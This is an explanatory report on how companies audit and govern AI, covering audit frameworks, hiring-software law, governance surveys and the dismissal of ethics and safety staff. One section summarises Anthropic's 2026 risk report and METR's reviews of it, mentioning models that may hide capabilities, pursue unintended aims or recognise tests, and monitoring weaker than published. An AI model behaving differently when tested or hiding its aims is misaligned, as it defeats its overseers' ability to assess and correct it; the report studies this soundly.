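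In the collection stage, auditors use a checklist to find out which documents exist. Two of the most useful are the model card, a short description of a model's purpose and performance, and the datasheet, which describes the data behind it. Documents are often missing or scattered between teams, and the auditors may make the product team write them afterwards. For the smile detector, the datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger, which gives the auditors a reason to test whether the booth works for older customers.

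During testing, the auditors test for the failures they ranked as most serious, partly through red teaming. They record how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and decide with the product team which risks need action. This stage produces a plan for reducing the risks, a history of the system's design and a summary report. Managers can then release the product, change it or drop it.

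The framework sets out how to audit a system, but Raji and colleagues do not say how a company should choose which systems to audit. A company could carefully follow all five stages for its photo booths and never audit the child abuse tool. The company's principles also limit what the auditors can object to. If the principles do not mention energy use, a system that wastes energy could pass.

Another difficulty is that auditors rely on documents written by people who may see little point in them. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at an AI start-up where about ten people in development and related roles discussed 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. They prioritised requirements that helped users or their own work, but regarded those meant mainly for verification as box-ticking. The study covers one small company, where Jarvers was the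 AI governance officer. If the attitude is common, auditors may receive documents that are complete but were written with little thought.

Researchers have tested the method in medicine. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), by Liu, Glocker and colleagues, adapted the five stages for hospitals and argued that developers and the health services using a system should share responsibility for auditing it. The same year, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published an audit of a system that finds hip fractures in X-rays. The system performed at least as well as radiologists overall, but it made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. Its balance between missed fractures and false alarms also shifted substantially when the researchers tried it on data from elsewhere. They treated both findings, which average accuracy alone would not have revealed, as barriers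 to safe use.

### The three lines

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies the model to AI developers.

In the three lines model of risk management, the first line is the people who build and run a product and manage its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, law, security or ethics, who write rules, advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs. They report to the board or its audit committee so that the managers they criticise can't easily suppress their findings.

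At the firm that makes the CV tool, the engineers who test for bias are in the first line. The AI governance lead, who tells them what to compare, is in the second. The third line would review the work of both, and might find that the engineers ran every test they were asked to run but the governance lead never told them to include ethnicity.

Most of the AI ethics leaders and review offices described so far belong to the second line. They help to design safeguards, so they cannot independently judge whether those safeguards work. Raji and colleagues' framework does not fit the division neatly, because its auditors may write missing documents themselves and help to plan the remedies. An auditor who did that would be judging their own work in the next audit, which a company could avoid by having different people carry it out.

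Critics of the model point out that banks had similar arrangements before the 2008 financial crisis and still took ruinous risks. Engineers may check their work less carefully if they expect two other groups to check it after them. The third line also needs people who understand AI, because a general auditor might confirm that a bias test exists without noticing that it measures the wrong thing. A firm of ten people could hardly staff three lines, and would do better to pay an outsider to audit its systems occasionally.

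### AstraZeneca's audit

Detailed accounts of company AI audits are rare because companies seldom let researchers watch. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2023) followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit. In such an audit, the auditors compare what a company does with ethical principles, in this case AstraZeneca's own, and not only with the law.

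AstraZeneca commissioned the audit in collaboration with an independent third party. The audit examined how the company governed its AI and whether its principles had become part of the way people worked.

The audit was one of several changes to AI governance at AstraZeneca. The company also wrote company-wide compliance documents and a playbook of advice for project teams, and set up an internal consultancy on responsible AI and a board to resolve difficult cases. Some of these changes came before the audit, so it is hard to credit them to the auditors. Preparing for the audit may have mattered as much as the audit itself, because a company that expects auditors has to decide what its rules are and who is responsible for them.

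Earlier research on ethics audits had concentrated on technical questions, such as how to measure bias. Mökander and Floridi found that AstraZeneca's main difficulties were familiar ones in running a large company:

- Its parts work with considerable independence, and a standard that suits a team looking for new drugs may not suit one that forecasts sales.
- The company had to decide what the audit would cover. "AI" can include anything from a large neural network to a simple statistical formula, and a broad definition creates a great deal of work on harmless software.
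- Staff had to hear about the new rules, understand them and change their habits.
- It was difficult to measure outcomes, in other words to tell whether the governance had made any AI system better.

The last difficulty matters most for judging audits. A year of close observation produced a good account of what an audit demands from a company, but no measured improvement in products or patient treatment. The study covers only AstraZeneca, which volunteered, supported the research financially and belongs to an industry long used to inspection. A software company with no tradition of keeping records would probably have found the same audit much harder.

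### What happens to the findings

An audit can change a product only if someone acts on its findings. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people who audit algorithms. Of these auditors, 80% reported that some of their recommendations were not implemented, according to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023).

The 80% figure is the share of surveyed auditors who had seen a company disregard at least one of their recommendations, not the share of recommendations that companies disregarded. An auditor who had made fifty recommendations and seen forty-nine adopted would still count towards it. The survey covered outside auditors as well as employees, and some of the rejected advice may have been bad.

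Later research has done more to explain the problem than to measure it again. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Colleagues generally welcomed the ethics workers' aims but might not act on recommendations that could delay a launch. The benefits of ethics work were also hard to show in the metrics companies use to judge staff. Companies reorganised often, so an engineer who had agreed to fix a fault might be on another team by the following month.

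AI audits could copy the routine financial auditors use for this. Each finding gets a named owner and a deadline, and the auditors return to check that it has been dealt with. Managers may accept a risk, but they must do so in writing, and the board sees a list of all open findings. If the maker of the CV tool tracked its findings this way, it could publish how many it had closed, rejected or left overdue, just as a company could publish the results of its pre-release reviews.

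### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to use publicity to make employers address bias in their hiring software. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor from outside the company has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. However, each company decides for itself whether the law covers its software.

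The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 12%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.6 would meet its duty to disclose, though it might give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim.

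Few employers have published the audits that New York City requires for hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs did not count. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer gives its output more weight than any other factor, relies on it alone or lets it overrule human judgement. A supermarket whose managers read CVs as well as the software's scores could therefore conclude that it did not have to publish an audit, even if the managers nearly always followed the scores.

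An employer with poor results has a reason to interpret the law this way. The published audits may therefore come from the employers with the best results, so they are an unreliable guide to hiring software in general.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how New York City enforces the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them, and those who did know might not have got through, because the city's telephone hotline misdirected three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls about the law. The department also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

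The gap between one case and 17 is a good reason to get a second opinion on any audit, including a government's. It also suggests that New York's results are weak evidence of what a better-enforced law could do. The city let employers decide whether the law covered them and rarely checked their decisions. If a law required every large employer to state which hiring software it uses, or that it uses none, employers that disclosed nothing would at least be breaking it.

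### An outside check of Anthropic's self-assessment

Some AI developers publish assessments of the risks from their own models. Among the most detailed is the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released in August 2026. Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's argument includes the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

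*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters. A company can use a self-assessment to report bad news, but it still chooses the methods and evaluates its own work. Anthropic's assessment included a review by Claude, its own model.

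METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a human second opinion on Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

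METR and Anthropic both called the risk "low", but for different reasons, and the difference matters for future models. If a model is safe because its training and safeguards work, a more capable successor may be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't yet do much damage, the reassurance weakens with each new model. The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

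Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but could not independently check its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor edits after receiving comments and did not change its conclusions.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments before, and its criticism has sometimes prompted a response from the company. Anthropic released its first assessment, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), with an internal review and one by METR. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the argument, and recommended better incident tracking and additional tests. When Anthropic published its next report, in February 2026, METR found that the section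 on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) then revised its review to account for planned changes to the report, which it expected Anthropic to publish. An auditor at an ordinary company would call this a finding with a response, although the response changed a document rather than a model.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October 2026, it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks, as Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in the Japanese online newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. The first results came in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already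 crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who had read only the public report could not easily have reached such a sharp disagreement.

With greater access, METR saw evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up their work, which is plausible for research on building AI faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are but cannot judge the missing evidence for themselves,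 and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

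## Whether stated principles reach product teams

An auditor may find that a company's AI principles had little effect on a product, but audits rarely explain why. To find out, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build AI products and people who try to make those products responsible. Much of this work uses the idea of decoupling, which sociologists developed in the 1970s to explain why an organisation's formal rules often have little to do with its daily work.

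### Two forms of decoupling, and ethics washing

In policy–practice decoupling, a company has a rule but its staff do not follow it. At the maker of the CV-screening tool, for example, engineers might skip the required bias test when a deadline is close. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the rule but it does not produce the intended result. The same firm might put every engineer through an ethics course and still sell a tool that ranks women as low as before.

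Ali and colleagues draw on the organisational theorists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who argue that means–ends decoupling, in which staff follow rules without anyone knowing whether they work, has become more common as the public expects more transparency. A company that ignores its own rules now looks dishonest, so it has good reason to enforce them. Bromley and Powell expect this decoupling mostly where results are hard to measure, as they are with fairness. A company's count of trained employees or completed assessments is therefore evidence that staff follow a policy, but not that the policy helps anyone.

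Ethics washing differs from decoupling because it implies intent. The CV firm would be guilty of it if it published a fairness principle to win customers while planning to sell the tool whatever the tests found. Decoupling can happen even when everybody is sincere, for instance if a manager writes a rule and the engineers who need it never hear about it. Outsiders can sometimes see the gap between principle and practice but seldom the motive, and some critics use "ethics washing" for the gap itself. The remedy depends on the motive, because a sincere company may need only clearer instructions and more time for testing, while one that never meant to keep its promises will probably need outside pressure.

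Some researchers reject the idea of a gap between principles and practice. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite Lorenn Ruster and Jenny Davis, who did fieldwork at three AI start-ups and describe principles and practices as "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving". For example, an engineer who has to choose a measure of fairness is also helping to decide what the company means by fairness. This view usefully corrects the idea that principles simply travel down from the board to the product team, but some questions remain simple, such as whether the team ran the bias test before the release.

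### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics inside technology companies. They argued that three ways of thinking common in the industry conflict with these employees' work: technological solutionism (the belief that engineering can fix social problems), meritocracy (roughly, trust in the judgement of talented people) and market fundamentalism (the belief that the market should decide). An ethics owner who thinks the company should not build a product at all has to argue against all three.

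Ali and colleagues looked for the practical obstacles that go with these beliefs, in one of the first detailed studies of ethics work inside technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without any focus on ethics, which gave the researchers a view from outside ethics work.

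Many interviewees named a lack of support from leaders as their main problem. Launches also took priority over ethics. Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money needed to meet those dates. Ethics workers usually had no authority to demand changes, so they had to persuade product teams to make them. One almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to these teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. That approach suits faults that also make a product worse, such as a CV tool overlooking good applicants, but it is less useful when customers want the harmful feature.

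Metrics such as revenue or monthly users were another obstacle. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing the platform down to prevent harm. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company's default was to leave the platform unchanged. Engineers who agreed to measure fairness often asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, and the ethics workers had no clear legal or philosophical answer.

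Reorganisations were a further problem. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier colleagues had already tried. Frequent reorganisations are especially damaging for ethics workers, who often depend on personal relationships because they lack formal power.

In these conditions, employees who object to a product take a personal risk. One interviewee left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and saw no protection for himself if he reported it. Many interviewees thought the pressure was greater for people from marginalised groups, and some mentioned the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. If an objection delays a launch, the objector's career may suffer, and the people who would have been harmed will probably never know about the objection.

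One of the four interviewees who did not work in ethics, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to generalise from, but their replies suggest that some product managers do not know whom to ask about AI ethics.

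A few of the study's interviewees described a more formal process, in which every product began with a compulsory impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. This resembles Microsoft's reviews, and the interviewees who had such a process generally liked it. Most had nothing similar for ethics, though their companies did have formal checks for privacy and security. The study mostly gives the ethics workers' side, and people who had left a company may have been unusually critical of it. The fieldwork took place around 2022, before most companies had begun to build products on generative AI.

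### What product managers say about their own power

Ethics workers and engineers often describe product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern changes a product. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers whether they see themselves this way. Google funded the research, which included interviews with 25 product managers in the US, mostly in the technology industry, and a survey of 303 people on Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

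Only about half of the survey's respondents called themselves product managers. Nearly a quarter worked in product marketing, and the rest included designers and engineers. The survey covered both people who built generative AI into products and people who used it for everyday tasks such as writing emails. Its findings on responsible habits around generative AI are therefore only partly evidence about product development.

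The product managers interviewed described themselves more as "guardrails" than as gatekeepers, upholding standards set by more senior managers. One trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible, because so many teams handle a product before its release. Another said that promotions depend heavily on shipping products, so stopping a launch without telling people how to move forward would be a "disaster".

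Smith and colleagues ask where responsibility ends if engineers think that product managers decide and product managers think that executives do. An executive might assume that the AI ethics leader is dealing with the matter, although many such leaders can only advise. A harmful product could then pass through the whole company without anyone deciding that the harm was acceptable.

The most common difficulty in the survey was a lack of clarity on what responsible use looks like, which about 77% of respondents reported for themselves or their team. Respondents also reported a lack of resources or tools (46%), training (39%) and incentives (37%). The 77% figure needs some caution because 27% ticked "none" in the same list of challenges. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people must have ticked both.

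Survey respondents also reported what they actually did. Smith and colleagues divide these practices into ones an individual can adopt with few resources and ones that need training, money or other people's cooperation.

| Practice | Share of 303 respondents | Smith and colleagues' group |
|---|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% | Low-resource, individual |
| Taking ethics or responsible AI training | 42.6% | High-resource, collective |
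| Asking about a model or its data to learn its limits | 38.3% | Low-resource, individual |
| Building transparency, for example through documentation | 30.7% | Low-resource, individual |
| Using methods that help to explain a model | 30.4% | High-resource, collective |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% | High-resource, collective |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% | High-resource, collective |
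| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 14.2% | High-resource, collective |
| None of these | 19.8% | |

Easier practices are generally more common, although training is an exception. Reading a chatbot's privacy terms takes one person a few minutes and delays nothing, while an audit needs specialists and may hold up a launch. This is discouraging for a product's users, because the rarer practices are the most likely to uncover a biased or dangerous product. It is mildly encouraging that four in five respondents reported doing something, often without much support from their employer.

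### "Up to fourteen times more likely"

Smith and colleagues write in their abstract that leadership commitment and organisational principles make some responsible practices "up to fourteen times more likely". That figure is actually for the effect of a written policy on generative AI on one practice, adversarial testing. The figures for leadership and principles are much lower.

The researchers used logistic regression, a statistical method for outcomes with two possible values, such as whether somebody does adversarial testing or not. They allowed for differences in company size and industry. The method produces odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two situations. If *p* is the probability that a person does the testing:

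odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

odds ratio = odds with the policy ÷ odds without it

An odds ratio above 1 means that the practice is more common where the condition is present. The paper gives these ranges across the eight practices:

| Condition at the respondent's workplace | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders have expressed commitment to responsible AI | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (data privacy) | 7.06 (training) |
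| Written policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

People with fourteen times the odds of doing something are less than fourteen times as likely to do it. Suppose that 5% of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying this by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 for people with a policy, which is a probability of 43%. In this example, people with a policy would be almost nine times as likely to do the testing.

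The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of shares is larger for common practices. If 30% of people without responsible AI principles at work had taken training, an odds ratio of 7.06 would mean that about 75% of people with such principles had taken it. People with principles would therefore be about two and a half times as likely to have taken training, rather than seven times as likely.

The highest figure is also likely to be imprecise, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents reported any adversarial testing and a few different answers could have changed it considerably. The finding that leadership, principles and policies were all associated with greater use of every practice is more reliable, because it does not depend on one unusual result.

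None of this proves that committed leaders or written policies cause people to act responsibly. The same respondents described both their workplace and their own behaviour in a single survey at one time. Somebody who does adversarial testing is more likely than a colleague in marketing to know that the company has a policy on it. People who want to appear responsible may also exaggerate both their company's commitment and their own good conduct. A company with a risky product may write a policy and hire testers because of that risk, in which case the policy itself might have no effect. Smith and colleagues suggest that some companies introduce policies and testing together as part of a single strategy.

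The interviews make a causal link more plausible. One product manager said clear expectations from leaders free other people to raise concerns. Another wanted managers to measure employees on responsibility, because otherwise everyone focuses on growth and speed targets. In the survey, clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices. The exceptions were protecting data privacy and building transparency, which people can do without much help. A stronger test would follow the same teams before and after their company introduced a policy or an incentive, and compare them with teams at companies that made no such change.

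### A workshop inside a start-up

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied one team before and after an attempt to involve it in AI governance, without a comparison group. The company, a start-up that makes training software for industry, was already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but this did not ensure that its developers knew what the EU AI Act would require of a particular product. None of its products counted as high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare early.

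Jarvers, the start-up's AI governance officer, reduced the relevant articles of the Act to 14 requirements and checked them with the chief technology officer. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner then attended a 90-minute workshop on the requirements. In small groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement and what else they could do. The whole group then placed the ideas on a chart of effort and impact. An outside facilitator took notes, and participants completed surveys before and after the workshop.

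The workshop led to a 12-month plan, and the company put the tasks into the same software that it uses to assign its ordinary development work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos describe what happened to three of the tasks over the next eight weeks:

- Two developers installed a system that records what the AI does, which took about 32 working hours. Engineers can now trace an error that a customer reports, when previously they had to rely on the customer's description. The system does not yet identify individual users, which the Act requires for certain high-risk products.
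- A two-hour check found that the company's chatbot already told users they were dealing with AI. The team wrote this down and changed nothing in the product.
- Jarvers and three developers spent about eight hours drawing diagrams of the software for its technical documentation. The developers considered the benefit beyond compliance negligible.

Of the three, only the recording system changed how the team works, and the developers had already planned to install it to find errors. The workshop showed them that it would also help meet a legal requirement, and may have sped up the work. Although the developers wanted the system, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day when the installation ran into trouble, because a customer's delivery was due.

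Attitudes changed more visibly. One participant wrote afterwards that they now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", and another said they had not realised how much the law had in common with the team's own interests. But seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. Some participants may have given polite answers, because the survey asked for names and a colleague who had designed the workshop would read the responses.

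This method is promising for a small company because it costs little and can reveal useful work that a governance officer would not have known about. It is less promising for duties that mainly help outsiders check a product, because the developers still disliked those duties. The study covered only eight people at one company over eight weeks, so it cannot show whether the enthusiasm lasts or whether the product becomes safer.

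### What nearly 3,000 companies disclose

Interviews and workshops cannot show how common these problems are. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) draws on the foundation's AI Company Data Initiative, which examined what 2,972 companies in 11 sectors had made public about their AI. The sample favours large companies and sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights.

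| What the company reports | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource dedicated to AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| The ability to trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
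| A formal model registry | 2.7% |

A model registry is a central record of a company's AI models. Without one, a supermarket chain's board could announce that it oversees AI and still not know that the personnel department had bought a CV-screening tool. The gap between 40% and 2.7% therefore looks like decoupling on a very large scale, with oversight at the top but few of the tools needed to make it work.

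But a company may have a practice without disclosing it. Companies normally describe their board committees in their annual reports, while a model registry is a working document that few outsiders ask to see. Some of the difference between the two figures must come from what companies are used to publishing. The foundation used a large language model to read the companies' documents and instructed it to record an answer only where the evidence was explicit. Where a document was unclear, the entry became "insufficient information". Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

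The 12.4% is best understood as a rough minimum for the share of companies with a human-oversight policy, and the true share could be much higher. But companies may not follow the policies they publish, so the share where a person actually oversees the AI could be lower than 12.4%.

Companies that already publish operational details provide a somewhat better test. Of the 836 that reported an impact assessment, only 28.7%, or about 240, also reported a human-oversight policy. The others' silence on oversight is a little more worrying because they were willing to describe some of their checks. It still doesn't prove that they lack a policy, since a company might publish its privacy assessments out of habit but not its other checks.

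People who quote the findings can easily confuse not reporting an assessment with not conducting one. Thomson Reuters, the information company, wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", whereas the foundation and UNESCO found that 72% do not report conducting any. Their publication also gives the share of companies that follow a recognised AI governance framework as 13% in most places but 28.7% in one. The 13% figure fits the rest of the text.

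### What compliance leaders report

Surveys can reveal practices that companies do not publish. In June 2026, the ethics and compliance company Ethisphere surveyed compliance leaders at 134 organisations, 89% of which had annual revenue above $1 billion. In Ethisphere's *The Cobbler's Children* (2026), 85.5% of the 117 who answered a question about safeguards reported a written policy or guidance on using AI. About 69% expected a person to review AI-generated work before anyone used it, and 58% had a process for approving new uses. Only 31.6% monitored or audited how people used AI tools.

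About 100 organisations had a policy and 37 had monitoring or audits, so at least 63 had a policy but no regular way to check whether staff followed it. Staff may have followed it anyway, since people often follow a sensible policy without supervision, but these organisations would find it hard to tell if they did not.

*An Open Letter to the New Chief AI Officer* (Petre, 2026) gives lower figures from the same survey, at nearly 75% with a policy and 28% with monitoring or audits. Petre, Ethisphere's head of marketing, counts all 134 organisations, including the 17 that skipped the question. On either count, far more organisations have a policy than have monitoring or audits. It is less clear whether these safeguards belong to compliance departments, as Ethisphere presents them, or cover whole companies, as Petre's letter seems to suggest. A compliance department might monitor its own use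 of chatbots without checking what the product teams build.

In a survey by Ethisphere and Ethena, only 10% of respondents considered their department very prepared for questions about AI from an auditor, a regulator or the board, and 13% required staff to document AI-assisted work. Ethisphere sells compliance services and Ethena sells AI tools for compliance teams, so both benefit if companies worry about weak controls. Ethisphere describes the results as directional rather than representative of all companies. However, most respondents ran compliance programmes and had little reason to make them look worse than they were.

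Petre also reports figures from companies in Ethisphere's 2026 World's Most Ethical Companies programme, which should have better controls than most. In the previous two years, 42% of them had carried out a separate audit of responsible AI use, compared with 82% for the risks posed by suppliers and other outside firms. In their codes of conduct for those firms, 86% reserved the right to audit them, but only 24% included a rule on AI. A supermarket chain with the audit right but no AI rule could demand to see its CV-tool supplier's records, but its code would contain no standard for judging them.

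## How much authority and independence AI ethics leaders have

An AI ethics leader has authority if the company must follow the leader's decisions, and independence if the leader can make them without fear of punishment. Each is of little use without the other. A supermarket chain's AI ethics officer might have written authority to suspend a CV-screening tool but never do so, because the head of recruitment decides the officer's bonus. An outside adviser has nothing to fear from the head of recruitment, but usually can't suspend the tool.

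Sceptics doubt that companies will give their own critics much of either. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, calls technology ethics in practice "vague and toothless" and argues that it lets companies call themselves ethical without changing much. Applied to AI ethics leaders, the sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The people an ethics leader must sometimes oppose can dismiss the leader or close the leader's team.
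- When they disagree about a product, those people usually gain from releasing it.
- Outsiders seldom learn that managers have overruled the leader, so the company pays little for doing so.
- Therefore, the leader cannot bind the company, in the sense of making it do something its top managers are determined not to do.

An AI ethics leader who can't compel a company to act may still persuade it, as doctors do with patients. The argument also depends on the leader having no outside support, such as a law.

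Many of the best-documented cases come from developers of advanced AI, where the relevant staff usually work on "safety". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found a form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. OpenAI's senior safety staff are therefore its closest equivalent to AI ethics leaders.

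### Dismissals and team closures

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not answer, she would agree on a date to leave. In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

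Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, said the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had sought internal approval too late. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent colleagues criticising its diversity efforts. In February 2021, within three months of Gebru's departure, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files outside the company.

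A company can also close a whole team. In March 2023, Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven by the end. The closure was part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the years.

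That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products. It said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

OpenAI closed two teams in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The Superalignment team, which looked for ways to make smarter-than-human AI safe, closed in May, the month its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. OpenAI described the closure as a way to integrate safety more deeply into its research. In October, Miles Brundage resigned as senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally as capable as people), and OpenAI then moved his team's members to other departments.

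Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained that August. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. His figures are one former employee's estimate and depend on whose work counts as AGI safety.

Like IBM's focal points, specialists who move into product teams may hear about problems early but find it awkward to oppose their own manager's launch. The move can therefore give them more influence over everyday choices and less independence when they want to stop a product.

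In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules on confidential information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

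Safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied misconduct in an open letter and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Even a justified dismissal could frighten other safety staff, who often need to discuss their work with outside experts and may not know exactly what they can share.

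These companies all dispute the motives that critics see in their decisions, but none denies that it had the power to remove the people or close the teams. The sceptic's premise depends only on that power. An employee who has watched a colleague leave this way may be afraid to argue next time, whatever the real reason for the departure. Ethics workers have described this fear in interviews.

### Who gains from a release

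David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and thought the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

In the essay, quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he thought OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

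OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Robinson knew the company's safety work well because his job had been to tell the public about it. But his resignation is one person's judgement, and many colleagues who knew the same facts stayed.

The pressure to release products can also affect how a company divides its resources. In mid-2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power. Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had planned to provide the fifth over four years and closed the team after ten months. But researchers who can't run their experiments have little evidence for opposing a launch.

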